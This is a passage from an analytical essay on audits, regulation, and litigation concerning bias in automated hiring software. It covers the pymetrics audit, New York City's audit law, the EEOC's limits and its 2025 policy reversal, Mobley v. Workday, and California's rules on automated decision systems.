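Wilson and colleagues, computer scientists at Northeastern University, audited pymetrics to check whether its code did what the company said. They read the code behind seven completed models and had the full data for one. They also tried and failed to get a biased model past the checks by manipulating the data on an employer's workers. The code applied the four-fifths rule correctly and did not use race or sex to train the models. The software did not stop a data scientist from releasing an untested model, but a checklist of more than 100 questions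 and a second reviewer made that unlikely. The auditors concluded that pymetrics had passed the audit.

Wilson and colleagues had agreed to a narrow scope. They did not question the choice of the four-fifths rule, examine combinations of race and sex, such as Asian women, or ask whether the games predict job performance. They tested the safeguards before launch, not how the models did after deployment. Their result is therefore compatible with what Bommasani and colleagues later found by counting what happened to applicants.

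Pymetrics paid for the audit through a grant to the university, and four of the published paper's eight authors worked for the company. To guard against this conflict of interest, the auditors received the money before delivering their findings, kept their tests secret from pymetrics, and retained the right to publish unfavorable results after giving the company 30 days to fix any problem. Wilson makes the contract and budget public in *Algorithm Audits*. These are good safeguards, but they depended on a willing company. Brookings' *Auditing employment algorithms for discrimination* examined early public audits of hiring software and the incentives around them, and concluded that auditing would not produce accountability on its own.

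Vendors share the Chamber of Commerce's view that software helps employers avoid unconscious bias. CBS News reported that Athena Karp, the head of the screening company HiredScore, told New York's city council that people who read résumés "can't un-see the things that cause unconscious biases", such as having attended the same college as an applicant.

Human bias is well documented, but that doesn't make any particular program an improvement. Bommasani and colleagues mention that the 108 employers in the experiment discriminated against applicants with distinctively Black names for 7% of positions. That figure isn't comparable to their own 10.62% for pymetrics, because the experiment compared equally qualified fictitious applicants, while the pymetrics figure covers real people whose qualifications nobody measured.

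Bommasani and colleagues cite some studies in which following an algorithm's advice led employers to less traditional or better applicants, and another in which people using algorithmic recommendations discriminated more than people deciding alone. The algorithms' design probably explains part of the difference. A screener that only looks for applicants who resemble past successful ones will keep choosing the same kinds of people, but one that also gives a chance to promising applicants from groups the employer has rarely hired can bring more Black and Hispanic candidates to interview.

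### New York City's audit law

In 2020 legislators began considering whether to give vendors' tests some legal weight. A California bill, SB 1241, would have created a legal presumption in favor of employers that used suitably tested assessments. In New York City, council member Laurie Cumbo sponsored Int. 1894, which would have required annual bias audits of automated hiring tools and notice to candidates. Karp supported the New York bill.

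In a letter of 11 November 2020, the Surveillance Technology Oversight Project's *RE: Int. 1894-2020* (2020), Upturn and eleven other organisations welcomed the aim of the New York City bill but warned that it could prove counterproductive, because vendors might comply by carrying out pro forma audits of their own products. The groups also argued that an audit before sale could never establish compliance with the city's discrimination law, which measures disparate impact against the applicants or workforce for a particular job, because only employers have those data. Bommasani and colleagues later documented the same weakness with real applications.

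The groups wanted independent annual audits much like those the Standards later specified. They also asked for penalties for selling or using a biased tool, a right for applicants to sue, and a broader definition that covered applicant-tracking systems and personality tests. Albert Fox Cahn, who led the Surveillance Technology Oversight Project, told the council that the bill as worded would be "a rubber stamp for some of the worst forms of algorithmic discrimination".

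The bill became Local Law 144 of 2021. The final version requires an independent auditor, but the audits cover only sex, race and ethnicity, and an employer may publish a poor result and go on using the tool. The city's guidance also still allows pooling. A vendor may give the auditor historical data from several employers, and the guidance's sample calculation appears to merge all of that data. The finance employer in the example above might therefore publish a ratio of 0.95.

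As of early November 2024, public audits covered about 2% of the Fortune 500, although nearly all of those companies use applicant-tracking software, which often includes automated screening. Some of the others may not hire in New York or may not use any tool that the law covers, but outsiders can't tell an employer with no covered tool from one that is ignoring the law. Employers largely decide for themselves whether the law applies to them, and Bommasani and colleagues cite research attributing the law's limited effect to this discretion.

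## The appeal to the EEOC to investigate before anyone complains

The EEOC cannot subpoena an employer's records until someone, such as a job applicant, files a discrimination charge. In *EEOC v. Shell Oil Co.* (1984), the Supreme Court contrasted this limit with the FTC's power to demand records without a complaint.

The arrangement works badly for hiring software because applicants seldom know how an employer screened them. Rieke and colleagues pointed out that the EEOC acknowledged in 2016 that victims "typically lack information about a discriminatory hiring policy or practice". Applicants who do suspect discrimination may not want to accuse a company they still hope to work for. As a result, the agency receives few charges and learns little about which tools deserve attention.

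Title VII also allows a member of the EEOC to file a Commissioner charge without waiting for a complaint, but these charges usually stem from complaints. For example, while looking into individual workers' complaints about attendance rules at some Verizon affiliates, the EEOC found that every affiliate had the same policy, and it used a Commissioner charge to cover them all. Upturn and its allies wanted the agency to start from its own research instead.

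### What the EEOC told Senator Bennet

In December 2020 Senator Michael Bennet and several colleagues asked the EEOC whether it had ever investigated new hiring technologies and whether it could study them without someone first filing a charge. The EEOC (2021) replied on 15 January that, to its knowledge, nobody had filed a charge over such technologies and it had brought no enforcement proceedings. The senators' letter had covered personality tests, and Kyle Behm's father had filed charges over one in 2012. The agency either did not count that test as a new technology or had overlooked the charges.

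Section 705(g)(5) of Title VII lets the EEOC make "technical studies" and publish the results. The agency gave four reasons to doubt that it could use this power on hiring software:

- Employers would probably not volunteer their data, for fear of a later Commissioner charge or lawsuit.
- The agency could not force them, because courts enforce its subpoenas only in connection with a charge.
- The data and methods might be trade secrets, and federal law restricts what the agency may disclose.
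- Findings about one employer might not apply to another.

The EEOC cited Rieke and Bogen's description of pymetrics for the last point. A tool trained on one company's best workers selects for different qualities than the same vendor's tool trained on another company's, so a disparity at the first company would not establish one at the second. This is a good reason not to presume that all of a vendor's customers are breaking the law, but it is a weak argument against doing a study. An agency could count how many positions show a disparity, as researchers later did with pymetrics' records, without assuming that the positions are alike.

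The EEOC said that other technical studies might be feasible, but that it could not comment on its authority or resources without knowing what they would entail.

### The memo of July 2021

The Biden administration took office five days after the EEOC's reply. On 13 July 2021 the ACLU, Upturn and six other organisations sent it a memo, *Addressing Technology's Role in Hiring Discrimination* (2021), which named Rieke as the contact. One of the four recipients was Jenny Yang, who had told Congress about the drafting of the Principles in 2020. She now directed the Labor Department's Office of Federal Contract Compliance Programs (OFCCP), which polices discrimination by federal contractors.

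The eight groups urged the EEOC to use its research power, working with large employers or vendors where appropriate. This does little to address the worry that companies would not cooperate. Some might, as pymetrics did with academics, but a study of companies that volunteer would probably make the industry look better than it is.

Commissioner charges are a better answer to the subpoena problem because they give the agency the same investigative power as an applicant's charge. But the groups wanted the EEOC to file them "when supported by its research and information gathering", and the agency had just explained that it could not compel employers to take part in research. It would therefore need a lead from another source.

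The Office of Federal Contract Compliance Programs (OFCCP) audited several thousand federal contractors every year without waiting for complaints, and a contractor's obligations covered all its hiring, not only the jobs that the government paid for. However, in the first stage, the desk audit, auditors requested the number of applicants and hires in each job group, but not the tests or software used to choose between applicants. The groups wanted each contractor to list its selection procedures for every job or job group, explain how it checked them for adverse impact, and describe any alternatives it had provided for disabled applicants.

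This proposal meets the EEOC's first two objections, at least for contractors, because they have to respond to an audit and OFCCP can begin one without a charge. But it relies on contractors keeping decent records, and OFCCP's reviews in 2020 found that many failed to document the number of their applicants and hires with disabilities.

The groups said less about trade secrets. They asked OFCCP to publish more about the practices it encountered "to the extent permitted by law", which would not change the legal limits. But those limits restrict what an agency can publish more than what it can examine, so they are a poor argument against investigating. The memo does not address the EEOC's doubt about applying one employer's results to another.

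The groups also wanted the agencies to revise the Uniform Guidelines to address disability discrimination and put more weight on job-relatedness. To show how little proof can suffice, Rieke and colleagues had cited a 2016 case in which a federal appeals court upheld a police promotion exam with a large disparate impact on Black and Hispanic candidates after a psychologist testified that it was "minimally valid". Since a revision would take time, the groups asked the EEOC in the meantime to explain the Guidelines' limits and to encourage vendors and employers to test their tools.

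### The "bottom line" policy

*Essential Work* also criticizes the Guidelines' "bottom line" policy, a complaint the memo did not repeat. Under this policy, federal agencies generally do not expect an employer to evaluate the separate steps of its hiring process if the process as a whole has no adverse impact. Rieke and colleagues argued that an employer whose overall results satisfy the four-fifths rule therefore has little incentive to find out whether one of its tests is screening out a protected group.

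*Connecticut v. Teal* (1982) shows why that matters, and also where the complaint goes too far. Connecticut gave employees a written exam for promotion to supervisor. About 54% of Black candidates passed, compared with 80% of white candidates, a ratio of roughly 0.68. The state then chose among those who had passed, and promoted 23% of all Black candidates and 13.5% of all white candidates. Four Black employees who had failed the exam sued, and the Supreme Court ruled for them 5–4. It reasoned that Title VII protects each person's opportunity to compete, so the state could not make up for a discriminatory exam by promoting other members of the same group.

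Employers can therefore use the policy to predict when agencies will usually leave them alone, but it doesn't protect them from a suit like the one in *Teal*. Such a suit is less likely over hiring software than it was for Connecticut, whose employees knew they had taken an exam and failed it. An applicant rejected by a résumé screener may not know there was a step to challenge. For that applicant, the agencies' policy matters more than the Court's ruling, and Rieke and colleagues were right in that respect.

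### Guidance arrives, and the requests continue

The EEOC set up an initiative on artificial intelligence within months of the change of administration. In January 2023 it published a draft enforcement plan that made automated hiring systems a priority. Upturn (2023) commented on the draft on 9 February, after Rieke had left, and asked for more Commissioner charges and for "creative" and "aggressive" use of the research power. The draft already included these systems, so Upturn's comments cannot be the reason they were there, and nothing in the record shows that the 2021 memo was.

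Upturn's comments quote Commissioner Keith Sonderling on the central problem. He said in 2021 that enforcement was difficult because "the employees do not know that they're being subjected to this technology". Sonderling was an unexpected ally, a Republican who had complained that the EEOC's January hearing included nobody from industry.

Upturn and the law firm Gupta Wessler had already filed a class charge against Meta in December 2022 on behalf of Real Women in Trucking. In one example, an employer advertised for truck drivers in North Carolina to Facebook users of any gender aged 18 or older. Facebook's system showed the advertisement to an audience that was 94% male and 5% female. Only 11% of the people who saw it were over 55, although people aged 55 and older made up more than 28% of the site's job seekers. Advocates could measure this disparity in who saw an advertisement, but they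 had no comparable view of who passed a screening test, as Upturn's fifteen applications had shown.

On 18 May 2023 the EEOC issued *Select Issues*, its guidance on Title VII, which confirmed that algorithms can count as selection procedures. Under the guidance, an employer can be responsible for a discriminatory tool that someone else designed, even if the vendor wrongly assured the employer that the tool had no adverse impact. An employer may also be responsible for the actions of a vendor acting as its agent, but the EEOC did not say when the vendor itself would be liable.

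The EEOC also warned that it might not accept compliance with the four-fifths rule as proof that a procedure was lawful, and it suggested that employers ask vendors whether they had relied on the rule or on a test of statistical significance. By that standard, pymetrics' assurance that every model satisfied the rule before launch would not have proved that the models were lawful. In its worked example, the agency applied the rule to a single step, a personality test scored by an algorithm, rather than to the final hires, which is closer to *Teal* than to the bottom-line policy.

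In another passage, the EEOC said that if developers had considered a less discriminatory version of a model, failing to adopt it could create liability. This would have helped complainants, who have to propose a less discriminatory alternative. Developers often produce several comparably effective versions, so the vendor's files might contain such an alternative.

The guidance had no legal force, and the EEOC's chair had approved it without a vote of the full Commission. In a letter of 25 January 2024, *EEOC priorities on automated systems and technological discrimination*, the ACLU, Upturn and four other groups asked the agency to turn such advice into formal guidance or rules, which they argued courts would be more likely to follow. They also asked it to explain when vendors are liable, either as employment agencies or as agents of employers.

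The six groups praised the EEOC's progress, including its first case about an automated hiring system. The agency had accused iTutorGroup, a tutoring company, of programming its software to reject women over 55 and men over 60, and the company paid $365,000 to settle. The software used an explicit age limit, so the EEOC did not have to show that a neutral-looking model had a disparate impact. The groups repeated the 2021 requests for technical studies and Commissioner charges, which suggests they did not think the EEOC had fulfilled those requests. But OFCCP had begun asking contractors about automated selection tools in its audits, much as the 2021 memo had proposed. The groups suggested that the EEOC use the contractors' answers in its own research.

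### The reversal

In January 2025, President Trump revoked the order behind OFCCP's race and sex audits. In April he signed Executive Order 14281, which directs agencies to give disparate impact low priority in civil-rights enforcement. That year the EEOC also removed its 2023 guidance from its website, along with its earlier advice on hiring software and disability. The agency would need statisticians and labor economists to analyse a hiring model, but it cut many of those posts, according to Seyfarth Shaw's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026), a law firm's survey for employers.

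On 15 September 2025 the EEOC told its field offices to close every pending charge that rested only on disparate impact. Bloomberg Law's *EEOC to Close Workers' Disparate Impact Job Bias Charges* (2025) reported a deadline of 30 September, with limited exceptions. Workers would receive "right to sue" letters by the end of October and then have 90 days to go to court. Charges that also alleged intentional discrimination could stay open, according to Venable's *Another Blow to Disparate Impact* (2025).

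The administration argues that disparate-impact liability encourages people to assume that any racial imbalance in a workforce results from discrimination. The executive order calls such liability a "key tool" of a movement that puts "racial balancing" ahead of merit, and says it unduly burdens businesses. According to an Associated Press story in Carrier Management (2025), the EEOC declined to discuss the memo but said it would comply with executive orders and continue to accept all charges and serve them on employers.

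Critics replied that workers had lost a publicly funded investigation. Christine Webber, a lawyer for employees, noted that the EEOC can make an employer provide information early on, which a private lawyer cannot do. Karla Gilbride, the agency's former general counsel, objected that the EEOC was closing charges because of their category rather than their facts.

Gilbride's objection is harder to answer. An employer that fears liability has some reason to watch its numbers by race, but an imbalance alone has never been enough to win under Title VII. The EEOC has limited staff and has to choose its cases, but it could have dropped weak charges and kept those with good evidence against a particular test. Closing all the charges also especially affects complaints about software, because intent is rarely the issue in them.

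A former Amazon delivery driver challenged the closures in October 2025. In *Cross v. EEOC*, the driver argues that Title VII requires the agency to investigate a charge that Amazon's delivery quotas effectively denied women bathroom breaks. Seyfarth Shaw thought one plaintiff's case was unlikely to change the EEOC's priorities.

By late 2026 the appeal to the EEOC was unlikely to succeed. A Commissioner charge over a screening tool's disparate impact would contradict the executive order, and the agency was preparing to rescind much of the Uniform Guidelines, which the groups had asked it to strengthen.

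### Private suits and California's rules

Applicants can still bring disparate-impact claims themselves, but they have to pay for the investigation. Seyfarth Shaw observed that private lawyers have been reluctant to take on large hiring cases because of the cost and the difficulty of identifying victims.

*Mobley v. Workday*, which began in 2023, is the main test of whether they can succeed. Derek Mobley alleges that Workday's screening software disadvantages applicants who are Black, over 40 or disabled. He sued Workday rather than the employers, so the case raises the question of vendor liability that the groups put to the EEOC in 2024. The EEOC filed a brief supporting Mobley when it still pursued such theories. In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin rejected the argument that Workday was an employment agency but allowed the claim that it had acted as the employers' agent to proceed.

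In May 2025 the judge let the age claim proceed provisionally as a collective action, which other applicants may join. Bloomberg Law's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025) described the standard at that stage as a "low bar". Federal courts disagree about whether the age-discrimination statute lets outside applicants, and not just employees, sue over disparate impact. According to Law360's *Workday Can't Knock Calif. Law Claims Out Of AI Bias Suit*, the judge also kept the California-law claims in June 2026 because Workday is headquartered in the state.

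More than 15,000 people have joined the age claim. On 10 November 2026 Workday asked the judge to break up that group and to refuse the wider classes the plaintiffs want for race, sex, age and disability. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises the two filings. Workday says that it made none of the hiring decisions, that each customer switches on and configures the disputed features, and that for most of the 15,000 "there is no evidence" that its AI scored them at all. According to Workday, the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age, because the data the company handed over contain no ages.

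Workday also points out that the plaintiffs report the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had enabled a disputed feature and from nearly 500 that had not. That comparison is little help in judging bias, since most applicants get rejection or silence from most employers. The argument about missing evidence is more serious, because an applicant whom the software never scored has no claim. It also shows that the information problem continues in court. More than three years after Mobley sued, the parties still dispute which applicants the software assessed. The judge will hear both motions on 9 March 2027.

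State regulators can also oversee hiring technologies. California's Civil Rights Council adopted rules on automated decision systems in employment that took effect on 1 October 2025. The rules confirm that the state's discrimination law covers these systems and count companies that screen applicants for an employer as its agents. Employers must keep data from the systems for four years. A court may consider whether an employer tested its system for bias, how good and how recent the testing was, and what the employer did about the results.

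The rules fall well short of the Standards because they do not require audits or require employers to tell applicants that software will assess them. A rejected applicant in California may therefore know no more than before. But under the four-year rule, records should exist if somebody asks for them, and the request need not come from an applicant. California law allows the director of the state's Civil Rights Department to file a complaint on their own initiative, much as a member of the EEOC can file a Commissioner charge.
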